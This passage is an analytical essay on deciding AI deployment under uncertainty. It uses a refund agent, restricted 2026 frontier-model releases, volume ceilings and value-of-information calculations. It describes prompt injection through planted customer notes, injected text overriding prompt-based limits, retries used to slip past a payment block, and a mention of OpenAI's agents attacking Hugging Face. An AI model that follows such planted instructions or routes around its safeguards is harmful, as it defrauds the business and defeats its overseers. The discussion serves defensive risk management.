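Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger, argues in *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context* (2019) that people can call a food safe if the judged probability of harm is small enough and the knowledge behind that judgement is strong enough. By this rule, an average probability isn't enough on its own. If 0.3% is small enough, the shop could call the well-tested agent with a *p* of 0.3% safe, but not the barely tested agent with the same average.

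Aven wants each probability reported with a rating of the knowledge behind it, because every judged probability depends on background knowledge, including assumptions that may be false. The same number can rest on strong or weak knowledge, as with the two shops that both rated over-cap payments as remote.

Flage and Aven published criteria for this rating in 2009, and *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reproduces them for use with AI. Knowledge is strong only if all four of these conditions hold:

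- People understand the phenomena well, and their models predict accurately enough.
- They have plenty of reliable data.
- Their assumptions seem very reasonable.
- Experts broadly agree.

If any one of them clearly fails, for example because there are no reliable data, the knowledge is weak. Knowledge between weak and strong is moderate. The claim that the refund agent's model will ignore planted notes would probably rate as weak, however many tests the model passed, because nobody can predict well which wording will fool a language model. The claim that the server refuses payments over the cap could rate as strong, since engineers can read the code.

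Aven's main worry is the severe event that analysts identify and then dismiss. Aven's *A Conceptual Foundation for Assessing and Managing Risk, Surprises and Black Swans* gives the example of the tsunami that damaged the Fukushima nuclear plant. Risk assessors had removed the tsunami from their lists because they judged its probability negligible. *Out of sight but still in mind* also warns against disregarding a severe event because its estimated probability is low, when that estimate rests on little knowledge. Aven suggests listing all events rated low risk and asking experts from outside the original team to look for evidence that they could happen. The shop could give its list of dismissed frauds to an investigator who had no part in writing it.

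Someone who trusts expected values can answer that doubts about an assumption should be included in the average. For example, including the 10% chance that payments bypass the server check changed the decision without a separate rule. This works for doubts that people can name, but less well for failures that nobody has thought of, because the calculation leaves them out.

But Aven's rule is also vague. It doesn't specify how strong the knowledge must be, or whether a lower probability can make up for weaker knowledge, so two careful reviewers could follow it and disagree. Aven accepts that managers must use judgement because he thinks no calculation can prescribe the decision. He would rely on risk calculations alone only if knowledge is very strong and uncertainty is small. Otherwise, he would add measures that help whatever goes wrong, such as backup safeguards, and would choose an action,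 monitor its effects and adjust it. This approach is similar to the restricted start in the table of plans.

The idea has reached official policy in Norway. The government's *Risk, development and follow-up* calls for risk assessments to take more account of the strength of knowledge. The country's petroleum safety regulator defines risk as the consequences of an activity "with associated uncertainty". This definition doesn't mention probability, but it adds no new legal requirements.

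### Acting when a threshold cannot be ruled out

Some older industries have numerical limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites an aviation rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Developers of the most capable AI models mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are hard to apply when tests don't show clearly whether a model has crossed them.

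Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards known as ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these safeguards, which make a model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and its weights harder to steal. The company had begun preparing them when its newest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which didn't need them. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, the company had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold for ASL-3 but could not rule it out. Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under the lower ASL-2 standard.

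OpenAI has followed a similar practice. In July 2025, it treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological capability without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 7 August 2026, from preliminary tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out the higher "Critical" level for cybersecurity in Astra, then an unreleased model. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

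OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model's reasoning for risky actions whenever it acted as an agent, including during training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would also slow until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says that the preliminary evidence and the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents both made the company's work on safeguards more urgent. By 1 September, the company had more evidence, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) replaced "cannot rule out" with a finding that Astra met the Critical threshold. A restricted release followed.

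In all these cases, the companies acted on less evidence than they would have needed to assert that the model was dangerous. This fits Aven's distinction between the evidence needed to accept a claim as scientific knowledge and the evidence needed to act on it in a particular decision. The two can differ because the consequences of being wrong differ.

The decision model shows when the practice makes sense. Let *q* be the chance that an AI model has the dangerous capability, with *p* at 5% if it does and 0.1% if it doesn't. If the original restrictions lose 40% of the benefit, restriction is better than full deployment once *q* is above about 7%. If the safeguards still remove 90% of the harm but lose only 1% of the benefit, because they affect few ordinary users, the boundary for *p* falls to about 0.011%. That is below 0.1%, so the developer should use them even if *q* is zero. A developer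 can therefore justify narrow safeguards on slight suspicion when they involve giving up little benefit, but needs a better reason to pause a whole project.

"Cannot rule out" is too loose to be a rule by itself, since no finite set of tests rules anything out completely. A developer could always use the phrase to justify acting early, or call the remaining doubt negligible to justify a release. Stating even a rough figure for *q* in advance would make the decision easier to check.

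The Astra decision looks good in hindsight because evidence confirmed the suspicion within 25 days, but one confirmation doesn't show how often such ratings are right. Judging the practice would also require looking at cases where a developer added safeguards and later found them unnecessary.

### When withholding also does harm

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacks strong versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against possible harms before they have proof. He argues that they forbid every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. They seem to give guidance only because people look at the risks of one option and overlook the risks of the others. *The Idea of Precaution* describes one such version, which requires people to prevent or limit possible damage even if they know only that the probability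 of damage is above zero. Under it, the shop could neither deploy the agent nor leave refunds to tired clerks, because both carry some risk.

Sunstein's objection is right about that version, but it is less effective against a weaker one that Aven also describes, which lets regulators act before the evidence of harm is conclusive but doesn't oblige them to. Aven prefers a broader "cautionary" principle, which can justify precautions even without scientific uncertainty. For example, Norwegian rules require fireproof panels to protect the living quarters on oil installations. Engineers understand fires there well, but the rule is still justified because people would die if one broke out and a panel is worth its cost. The default to restriction is defensible on the same terms, as long as someone weighs its drawbacks against the harm it prevents.

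The comparison is wrong if it values withholding at zero when the true value is different. *Managing Inherent Risk* (2026) makes this point about ground-based air defence. The system can cause accidents and become a target, but it also reduces the threat from the air, so the assessment has to compare deploying it with not deploying it. The refund agent might also prevent mistakes that clerks now make. If those mistakes and the delays cost 1 per period, the true benefit of the agent is 2, and both boundaries double, to 0.89% and 12%. At an average *p* of 0.59%, full deployment is then worth 1.41 and restricted deployment 1.14, so the decision changes from restricted to full deployment.

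Restrictions can also prevent less harm than people expect. *Contributions to risk management*, a Stavanger thesis, points out that safety measures can have offsetting effects and that decision-makers can give caution too much weight. Requiring a clerk's approval might lead the fraud team to stop checking payments afterwards, because it assumes the clerk has already checked them. If more than 60% of the original harm remained, the restricted version would not be the best option at any value of *p*.

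### Restrictions that never lift

A temporary restriction often becomes permanent because the reviewer who lifts it may take the blame for a loss, while nobody blames her for leaving it in place. In the table of plans, the restricted start is worth 0.79 if someone reviews it after a tenth of the period and 0.54 if nobody does. The case for restricting under uncertainty therefore depends heavily on that review.

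The shop can reduce this problem by giving each restriction an end date, as it does for exceptions. To renew the restriction, someone has to state which claim is still unresolved and who is collecting the evidence. In a high tier, reaching the end date should require a decision by someone who is also accountable for the consequences of waiting. If the restriction lifted automatically, a supplier could win full deployment by delaying the tests. Sometimes the evidence will stay weak because the harm is too rare to measure, and the shop must then make a permanent decision based on the average it has.

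### Strong advice on weak evidence

In medicine, weak evidence is not always a reason for caution. Many medical organisations use GRADE, a system that rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. Weak evidence usually leads to a weak recommendation. One exception is a life-threatening emergency in which a treatment may help and the alternative is probably death. Doctors may then strongly recommend the treatment despite the weak evidence.

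In another exception, GRADE allows a strong recommendation against a treatment with modest, well-established benefits if weak evidence suggests that it could cause a catastrophe. The evidence is weak in both cases, but the advice differs because the consequences of being wrong differ.

Suppose a hospital's patient-sorting software fails on a crowded night, and the only replacement is a poorly tested AI tool. If the staff can't keep up and patients may die waiting, the hospital could reasonably use the tool until morning, with a nurse checking its most urgent decisions. A refund backlog is not this kind of emergency, because customers can wait a few days for their money.

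## Reducing the scope of a system

An organisation can reduce the scope of most systems with eight levers, and each one limits something different.

| Lever | What it limits | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Which steps the system can complete itself | It recommends refunds but can't pay them |
| Human approval | Which actions go ahead unseen | A clerk approves each payment |
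| Users | Who can make requests | Only customers with a year of past orders |
| Volume | How often a failure can repeat | 300 cases a day |
| Transaction size | The loss from one action | $50 a refund |
| Tools | Which kinds of harm are possible | No access to other customers' records |
| Place | The conditions the system has to handle | Only the English-language site |
| Duration | How long a hidden fault can continue | 30 days |

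A mechanism that doesn't depend on the model's output has to enforce these limits, as Srivastava's *R-BED* requires for every limit on an agent's actions. A prompt telling the agent to pay no more than $50 doesn't qualify, because instructions planted in text the agent reads may override it. The US Department of Energy advises teams to start with the lowest level of capability that can do the task, and to limit an AI workflow's time, cost, retries and actions. The limit on retries is easy to overlook, but an agent that can resubmit a blocked payment a thousand times may eventually find a version that goes through.

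A limit may also need a second one to be effective. With a $50 cap and no limit on the number of claims, a fraudster can split a $500 claim into ten $50 claims, so the shop also needs a daily maximum for each customer.

### Blocking the harmful pathway

A harmful pathway is the chain of events that leads from a failure or an attack to a loss. For a refund above the cap, a customer plants a note, the model requests the payment, the payment server accepts it, and the money leaves the account. A server check that refuses the payment breaks this chain, while letting fewer customers use the agent leaves it intact for those who still can.

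Suppose a service has 100,000 users, and 100 of them would use a dangerous function to attack someone (all numbers here are invented). If the company gives the function to a random 5% of users, about five attackers will get it, and the chance that none will is less than 1%. Going from 100 attackers to about five is a large improvement if each attack costs someone $200. But if a single attack could shut down a hospital, the limit isn't enough, because at least one attacker will almost certainly have the function. The company would have to remove it or give it only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked.

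Suppose a fleet of driverless cars sometimes fails to detect pedestrians in heavy rain. Halving the fleet roughly halves the expected number of collisions, but every remaining car still has the fault. Keeping the cars off the road in rain removes the dangerous situation, provided they can stop safely when a storm starts during a journey. Restricting them to certain districts helps only if those districts have few pedestrians. If engineers don't yet know what caused a failure, they can't tell which conditions to avoid, and the only options may be to shrink the fleet or take every car off the road.

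To test a restriction, the shop should name the harm, trace the steps that lead to it and identify the step the restriction prevents. Someone should then try to cause the harm with the restriction in place, including by other routes. For example, if the shop removes the agent's payment tool but still lets it issue store credit, a fraudster can get the credit instead.

For refunds, where most losses are small, reducing the numbers can be enough, and the shop can calculate how much volume is too much.

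### The volume ceiling for refunds

In the synthetic scenario in Srivastava's pilot paper, one case in a hundred is an unsafe attempt (*q* = 0.01). Each attempt that gets through costs $200 (*l*), and the shop tolerates a loss of $300,000 a year (*A*). Reviewers can check 600 randomly chosen cases a day (*B*) and catch 85% of the unsafe attempts they see (*ρ*).

At *V* cases a day, the expected annual loss without reviewers is 365*Vql*, which is $730 × *V*. Containment is the share of unsafe attempts that the shop stops before payment. To stay within the limit, the shop needs containment of at least

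*d* = 1 − *A* / (365*Vql*)

or none if the result is negative. At volumes above 600, the reviewers achieve containment of *ρB*/*V*.

| Cases a day | Annual loss without review | Containment needed | Containment achieved | Annual loss with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $219,000 | 0% | 85% | $32,850 |
| 920 | $671,600 | 55.3% | 55.4% | $299,300 |
| 1,644 | $1,200,120 | 75.0% | 31.0% | $827,820 |

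The ceiling is about 921 cases a day. The reviewers cancel out the expected loss from 510 of these cases (0.85 × 600), and the expected loss from the other 411 reaches the $300,000 limit.

At 1,644 cases a day, the shop would need 1,451 reviews a day, more than double its capacity of 600. If it required approval for every case, the queue would grow by 1,044 cases a day. An audit after payment could not stop bad payments, because the money would already be gone. Even if the shop recovered half of the bad payments the audit found, the expected loss would be $1,013,970.

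The ceiling is only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate it. If 2% of cases were unsafe attempts instead of 1%, the ceiling would fall to about 715.

### Carrying evidence to a wider scope

At 300 cases a day, the shop's losses would be acceptable even if the reviewers contained none of them, so a pilot at that volume may not test whether they could contain the losses at 1,644 cases a day.

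Srivastava's rules for reusing evidence depend on which part of the scope changes. Evidence about an agent that only recommends refunds never counts for one that pays them, and evidence collected while a clerk checks every case never counts for spot checks. Evidence also can't carry over to a higher transaction limit. It can carry over to a higher volume, up to six times the original, but only if the team has justified and evaluated the assumption that it still applies.

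Going from 300 to 1,644 cases multiplies the volume by about 5.5, which the volume rule allows. Suppose reviewers caught all 59 bad refunds planted during the pilot. This shows with 95% confidence that they catch at least 95% of bad refunds, but Srivastava credits only the 85% that the plan assumed. If the team expects detection at the higher volume to be 0.85 times the pilot rate, the credited rate falls to about 72%. With 1,451 reviews a day, the expected loss is then $434,826 instead of $299,774, and the shop has to extend the pilot.

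If the team gives no ratio for detection, the pilot evidence does not count. The team can't reuse a ratio it worked out for savings, because the agent might save the same time per case at any volume, while reviewers might miss more fraud as they get busier.

The shop could avoid these assumptions by planting bad refunds in a review queue of the length expected at the proposed volume. With 1,451 reviews a day, the reviewers must catch 85% of the unsafe attempts they see, and catching all of 19 planted refunds would be enough to show that they do. But reviewers who catch exactly 85% have only about a 5% chance of finding all 19, so the shop will probably fail this test unless it plans for more reviews or better detection than the minimum.

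Waiting for real fraud takes much longer. If one case in a hundred is an unsafe attempt, the shop needs 7,211 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least 59 attempts. That takes 24 days at 300 cases a day, but about 16 months at the limited pilot's 15 cases a day. The shop still needs real traffic to learn how common fraud is, how many honest customers the reviewers turn away, and whether fraudsters change their methods.

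Bad results from a small pilot usually carry over to larger deployments more easily than good ones. A planted note that misleads the model in the pilot can also mislead the same model when it handles more cases.

Software that enforces such rules can also have gaps. An independent review found that an earlier version of Srivastava's program approved the expansion when one safeguard had no evidence behind it, and also when reviewers had caught none of 59 planted attempts. He has since closed both gaps. The sixfold limit and the other cut-offs are his own policy choices, and he acknowledges they need testing in real organisations.

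### Restricted releases in 2026

Several developers restricted their most capable models in 2026, partly by choosing who could use them. In early April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme. According to Anthropic, the model had found thousands of severe software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected similar capabilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would misuse them, and wanted to use the model for defence first.

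The programme began with nearly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported that Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations, which had to meet its security requirements before getting access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic said it would not make the model widely available without "highly robust safeguards".

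In June, Anthropic released one underlying model at two scopes, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners. According to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*, Fable 5 uses classifiers to detect requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity and hand them to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions and conceded that the classifiers would catch some harmless requests.

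Access to Mythos 5 then changed for a different reason. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the model became unavailable, and the company restored it for a set of US organisations after the US government lifted export controls. The next version, Mythos 5.1, was again available only to a small set of vetted organisations.

Google took a similar approach with Gemini 4 Argon, which it introduced on 30 September. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google limited access because of the model's advanced cybersecurity capabilities, and planned to improve its guardrails using feedback from early testers. The first users included members of the company's Fairwind Program for cyber defenders. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out the admission rules:

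- Google checks an organisation's security history and ethical record.
- Only internal teams for cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) may use the model.
- Each user has to log in individually, with protection against phishing.
- The organisation must track what its employees do with the model, and can't share or resell access.

These rules matter because the defenders get the model without its usual cyber guardrails, according to Mint's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon*. Anyone who stole a defender's account could also use the model without those guardrails. The login and tracking rules make this harder, but they may not stop an employee who decides to misuse the model.

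Two weeks after the launch, Google opened Argon to paying developers, businesses and subscribers, but not to free users, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers tests of how many kinds of misuse the safeguards address and how well they resist attack. These tests are the right kind of evidence for a wider release, since the public version depends on those safeguards. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the report, notes that Google's assessment could not rule out that the model itself had reached various danger thresholds.

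OpenAI similarly separated the functions of GPT-6 Astra, limiting the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers after the model crossed its "Critical" threshold.

Anthropic and Google both first restricted who could use a model and then, for the public, relied more on restricting what it would do. Vetting fails to block the harmful pathway if attackers can get in through an approved organisation, and classifiers fail if attackers can disguise their requests. A developer needs different tests for each, so a good record among 200 vetted organisations is weak evidence that the classifiers will stop attackers among the public.

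### How restrictions fail

A restriction that works at first can weaken over time. Human approval is especially vulnerable because a reviewer who sees hundreds of sound requests may stop checking them closely. In *R-BED*, Srivastava considers human oversight effective only if the reviewer has enough information, time, competence, authority and independence to notice a mistake and overrule the system.

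Time is often the first of these to run short. If the staff who can properly review 600 refunds a day have to approve all 1,644, they have just over a third of the usual time for each. The records would still show that a person approved every payment, but if detection fell to 40%, the expected loss would be about $720,000 a year, more than twice the limit. The shop can track the detection rate by planting bad refunds regularly, as a single test before launch won't reveal a later decline.

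A system's scope can also widen without anyone deciding to widen it. If the shop starts at 300 cases a day and grows by 10% a month, it passes the 921-case ceiling in the twelfth month. The payment server should therefore stop accepting cases from the agent at the approved limit. The shop should also measure each increase from the volume at which it collected the evidence. Otherwise, a team could use the sixfold allowance twice, going from 300 cases to 1,800 and then to 10,800, without new tests.

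Restricted access also gives some people an advantage over others. The programmer Simon Willison thought the security risks might justify a large effort to get ahead of them, but he called the decision not to release Mythos Preview generally "bad news" for those outside the group of trusted partners. Anthropic's programme partly addresses this with $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, and everyone who uses a partner's software benefits when the partner fixes it. But a small company that writes its own software gets no help with the flaws in it, and may face attackers who have obtained a similar model elsewhere. Developers could reduce the unfairness by publishing their admission criteria and letting smaller organisations apply through a shared security team.

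Charging for access is a poor substitute for vetting. A payment record may make an abuser easier to trace, but it doesn't show what a user intends to do, and the fee excludes honest users who can't pay.

Restrictions can cost more than they save. In one of Srivastava's synthetic designs, automated checks send suspicious refunds to reviewers. At 1,644 cases a day, this has the highest net value of the designs he compares, about $2.01 million a year, but its expected loss of $333,033 is 11% over the limit. He considers two restrictions that would bring it within the limit:

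| Restriction | Expected annual loss | Annual net value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 cases a day | $283,605 | $1,711,497 |
| $100 limit on each refund | $166,517 | $1,576,244 |

Lowering the volume reduces the expected loss by about $49,000 but gives up almost $300,000 of net value. If the automated check flagged 90% of unsafe attempts instead of 85%, the design would be within the limit at full volume. The shop should find out what that improvement would cost before it turns customers away. The benefit of the $100 limit is also less certain than it looks, because the calculation assumes that the average loss halves, and fraudsters might respond by making more claims.

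Some restrictions leave a system that isn't worth running. If the shop serves only 600 cases a day and has a clerk approve each one, the expected loss is just $65,700 a year, or $0.30 a case. But each case saves $2.00 in handling and uses $1.80 of review time, which leaves only $0.20 to cover that loss. The shop therefore loses ten cents on every case, or $21,900 a year.

### What a restriction order should contain

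A restriction order records what the system may do, why it may not do more, and what would change those limits. The order below is an invented example for the refund agent's limited pilot.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | The tested build, with its model, prompt, tools and permissions |
| Scope | Pays after a clerk's approval; English complaints only; 15 cases a day; $50 a refund |
| Unresolved claims | Clerks catch wrongful refunds; staff stop a failure in time; no unauthorised refund completes |
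| Pathway blocked | Over-cap payments, which the server refuses |
| Harm still possible | Wrongful refunds below the cap, up to $22,500 over the pilot |
| Who loses out | Spanish-speaking customers, who wait for a clerk |
| Enforcement | The payment server counts cases, applies the cap and ends payment access on day 30 |
| Evidence that would allow 300 cases a day | 29 planted bad refunds, none missed, at that workload; 29 staff drills, none failed; a formal check of the server code; 30 days of reconciled payments, none unauthorised; accuracy tests in Spanish |
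| Who collects the evidence | The head of payments, with an independent tester |
| Immediate stop | Any over-cap payment or leak of customer data |
| Approver and expiry | The support manager; 30 days |

The $22,500 is the most the shop could lose on refunds if all 450 cases were fraudulent and the server enforced both limits. The expected loss is much lower, but the approver is accepting the risk of losing up to that much if the estimate of fraud is wrong.

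The evidence required to lift the restriction should be specific enough that two people would agree on whether the shop has it. "Highly robust safeguards" would need a list of attacks and a maximum success rate to meet that standard. The evidence in the example would support 300 cases a day but not 1,644, because the clerks would face a much longer queue at that volume.

The agent's permission to pay refunds expires on day 30. The agent then goes back to recommending them unless the approver signs a new order.

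## Requesting more evidence or rejecting the system

A reviewer who won't approve a system on the present evidence can ask for more or reject the system. More evidence is worth requesting if it could change the decision, the team can collect it safely, and it is worth the effort and expense. Otherwise the reviewer should decide now, which often means rejecting the system but could also mean restricting it permanently.

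New evidence may settle a claim graded "unresolved" either way, but more trials of the same build seldom change a grade of "contradicted". In the synthetic refund example from *R-BED*, 3 of 20 planted notes led the agent to request an over-cap payment. At 95% confidence, this rules out a success rate below about 4% for such notes. A thousand more trials would measure the rate more precisely, but would almost certainly not show that the notes rarely work, so the team has to change the agent or rely on another safeguard.

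The program that accompanies Srivastava's pilot paper makes a similar distinction for safeguards. It returns "insufficient" if the safeguard would be good enough as planned but the evidence can't yet show that it performs that way, and it reports how many more planted attempts are needed to find out. It returns "fail" if the plan is inadequate even on its own assumptions, or if even the most favourable estimate from the evidence is too low, as when reviewers catch none of 59 planted refunds.

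The program can still recommend collecting evidence that wouldn't help. At 1,644 cases a day, 600 daily reviews leave the shop's expected loss far above its limit even if the reviewers perform exactly as planned, so no pilot result could make the plan acceptable. But if the only evidence comes from the smaller pilot, the program recommends extending the pilot, because it checks whether the evidence applies before it checks the plan. The shop should calculate the plan's expected loss before deciding whether to collect more evidence.

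### The value of perfect information

The expected value of perfect information is the most that a decision-maker should pay to learn the truth before choosing. To calculate it, take the average result if the shop could learn *p*, the chance of serious harm, and then pick the best action. Then subtract the average result of the best action available now:

EVPI = E[max value of an action, given *p*] − max E[value of an action]

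The values can come from the payoff model in the discussion of weak evidence. Full deployment brings a benefit of 1, a serious harm causes a loss of 100, and restrictions keep 60% of the benefit and 10% of the expected harm. Suppose *p* is 0.1% with probability 0.8 and 5% with probability 0.2. All these numbers are invented.

| Action | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 5% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | 0.90 | −4.00 | −0.08 |
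| Restricted deployment | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the shop can only release the agent or refuse it, it should refuse, which is worth 0. Perfect information would be worth 0.72, because the shop would then release the agent in the 80% of cases where *p* is 0.1%, for an average of 0.8 × 0.90.

If the shop can also restrict the agent, its best choice now is worth 0.49. Perfect information would raise this to 0.74 (0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10), so the information is worth only about 0.25. A safe interim scope removes about two-thirds of the value of waiting for an answer, because the shop already gets much of the benefit and avoids most of the harm.

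These values depend on the starting probabilities. If the shop thought there was only a 2% chance that *p* was 5%, it would deploy fully now, and perfect information would be worth 0.08.

### The value of a particular study

No real study gives perfect information. The value of a particular study is the average improvement from choosing an action after seeing the study's result rather than before. Statisticians call this the expected value of sample information.

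Suppose a test passes 90% of safe agents (*p* = 0.1%) and 20% of unsafe ones (*p* = 5%). Before the test, the agent has a 20% chance of being unsafe. A pass lowers this to about 5%, so the shop should deploy fully. A fail raises it to 67%, so the shop should keep the restriction. The average result with the test is 0.55, which makes the test worth about 0.06. If it costs more than that, the shop should skip it and keep the restriction. If the shop had no restricted option, the same test would be worth 0.49.

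A slightly worse test would be worth nothing, because the shop would keep the restriction after either result. If 40% of unsafe agents passed, an agent that passed would still have a 10% chance of being unsafe. The average *p* would be 0.59%, too high for full deployment. A reviewer can often spot this problem without estimating any probabilities, by writing down the action that would follow each possible result. If the action is always the same, the study can't help with this decision.

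Delay also reduces a study's value. If the shop withholds the agent during the study instead of running it with permanent restrictions, even perfect information is worth waiting for only if it arrives within about a third of the period, and the better test's result only if it arrives within about a tenth. If the shop runs the restricted agent during the study, a delay only postpones the gain.

A study is also worth more when more decisions depend on its result. A study worth 0.06 to one shop is worth about 59 to a supplier whose 1,000 customers face the same choice. Suppliers or public laboratories may therefore have good reason to pay for tests that no single customer could justify.

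Srivastava uses the value of perfect information as a quick upper limit on what a pilot can be worth. In his synthetic refund example, a live pilot of the agent that pays refunds on its own would cost $200,000. Perfect information about the agent's financial value is worth only $88,629, so no pilot could justify that price on financial grounds. The pilot also fails on safety, because his risk rules prohibit live use of this agent.

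Srivastava instead recommends a $15,000 shadow run to measure the agent's error rate, which could later support a pilot in which a clerk approves each payment. Since no money moves, the run gives no information about the agent's financial benefit. He doesn't estimate what the information about risk is worth, so the case for spending the $15,000 rests on judgement.

He considers a $140,000 pilot for the agent that pays after approval. The information from the pilot has a calculated value of $335,104, but this assumes that a good result could lead to expansion. At the proposed scope it couldn't, because the agent's risk tier would be too high even if every required safeguard worked. He therefore advises redesigning the scope before deciding whether to fund a pilot.

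The value of perfect information can also greatly overstate the value of a test. In another of his examples, perfect information is worth about $1.14 million, while a test with 59 planted attempts is worth about $365,000.

### Sequential tests

A team requesting more evidence can stop testing as soon as the answer is clear, so it doesn't have to choose the number of trials in advance. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a method for this in the 1940s, called the sequential probability ratio test. After every trial, the team uses the evidence so far to decide whether to accept, reject or continue testing.

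The team first chooses an acceptable failure rate, *p*₀, and an unacceptable one, *p*₁. After *n* trials with *k* failures, it calculates how much better the unacceptable rate explains the results than the acceptable one:

Λ = (*p*₁/*p*₀)^*k* × ((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀))^(*n* − *k*)

Suppose the rates are 0.1% and 1%, and the team wants at most about a 5% chance of rejecting a system with the lower rate and at most about a 5% chance of accepting one with the higher rate. The team accepts the system if Λ falls to 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, rejects it if Λ reaches 19, and keeps testing while Λ is between those values.

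Each clean trial multiplies Λ by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, so Λ reaches 1/19 after 326 consecutive clean trials. Each failure multiplies Λ by 10, which cancels about 254 clean trials.

| Failures so far | Accept at trial | Reject if the latest failure comes by trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 326 | n/a |
| 1 | 581 | Never |
| 2 | 837 | 185 |
| 3 | 1,092 | 440 |

A fixed-length test would need 628 trials, with at most two failures allowed, to meet the same error limits. The sequential test takes about 410 trials on average if the true failure rate is 0.1%, and about 250 if it is 1%. The zero-failure bound needs only 299 trials without a failure to rule out a rate of 1%, but a system with a true rate of 0.1% would fail that test about a quarter of the time.

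Wald's test also lets a team keep testing after a failure, if the team chose the two rates and the error limits beforehand. Like a fixed test, it needs independent, realistic trials. If the true rate lies between 0.1% and 1%, the test can run for a long time and end in either answer, so the team should set a maximum number of trials. If the test reaches that maximum without an answer, the claim remains unresolved.

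The test also doesn't account for how serious a failure is. One failure in 200 trials leads to "continue", which is reasonable if the agent paid a $20 refund in error, but the shop should stop the test if the agent exposed the whole customer database.

### Four options for health technologies

Health services have faced the choice between waiting for evidence and giving access for much longer than AI developers. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments and devices to use. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2012), in *Informing a decision framework*, proposed a way for it to choose among four recommendations:

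- Approve: the health service can use the technology without further research.
- Approve with research: patients get the technology while researchers study it.
- Only in research: patients can get it only by taking part in a suitable study.
- Reject: the health service doesn't use it, and no further research is requested.

The starting point is whether the technology is cost-effective, meaning that it should produce more health than the same money would produce elsewhere. The choice then depends on whether more research is worthwhile and whether approval would prevent it. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2016), in *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies*, set out the sequence in full. For technologies without significant irrecoverable costs, the main results are:

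| Expected to be cost-effective? | Research | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not worth its cost | Approve |
| Yes | Worthwhile, and possible after approval | Approve with research |
| Yes | Not possible after approval, and worth more than early access | Only in research |
| No | Worthwhile, and possible without approval | Only in research |
| No | Not worth its cost | Reject |

Approving a treatment can prevent further research on it, because the manufacturer then has little reason to pay for studies and doctors may consider it unethical to deny some patients an approved treatment for a trial. Similarly, if the shop sends every complaint to the refund agent, it no longer has cases handled by clerks for comparison. It could keep some by continuing to send a random tenth of complaints to clerks.

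Some side effects are so rare that they appear only once a technology is in wide use. In that case, Claxton and colleagues would allow approval with research even for a technology that isn't expected to be cost-effective, but only if the evidence is worth more than the health lost by using the technology. This reasoning is much less suitable for an AI system that might cause severe harm, because the first evidence of the problem could be an accident.

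### Costs that nobody can recover

Claxton and colleagues also ask whether approval would commit significant costs that can't be recovered if the decision later changes. These can include spending on new equipment, or a high initial cost for each patient when a treatment produces its benefits only over many years. Patients with a chronic condition can often wait for better evidence, which keeps the option of treatment open, but acutely ill patients usually can't.

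Irrecoverable costs can make "only in research" better than "approve with research", even if the technology is expected to be cost-effective and the research could continue after approval. These costs matter only if something might change the decision later, such as the result of a study or a fall in price.

In the payoff model, suppose the shop will learn *p* after a tenth of the period, either by running the agent in its restricted form or by testing it in a sandbox. Suppose also that any live use has a set-up cost the shop can't recover.

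| Plan | No set-up cost | Set-up cost of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted use during the study | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Sandbox only during the study | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Restricted use is better if there is no set-up cost, because the shop earns something while it learns. The set-up cost makes the sandbox slightly better, because the shop avoids paying to set up an agent that turns out to be unsafe. Rejecting a system can also be expensive if people already depend on it. Claxton and colleagues would count the cost of removing a technology that doctors have widely adopted, which strengthens the case for continuing to use it during research.

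They also ask whether other uncertainties will resolve with time. This is especially important for AI. If a supplier plans to replace its model in two months, a six-month study of the current model will produce evidence about a system that nobody uses anymore. The shop should wait for the new model, or study a part that will stay the same, such as the payment server or the clerks' reviews.

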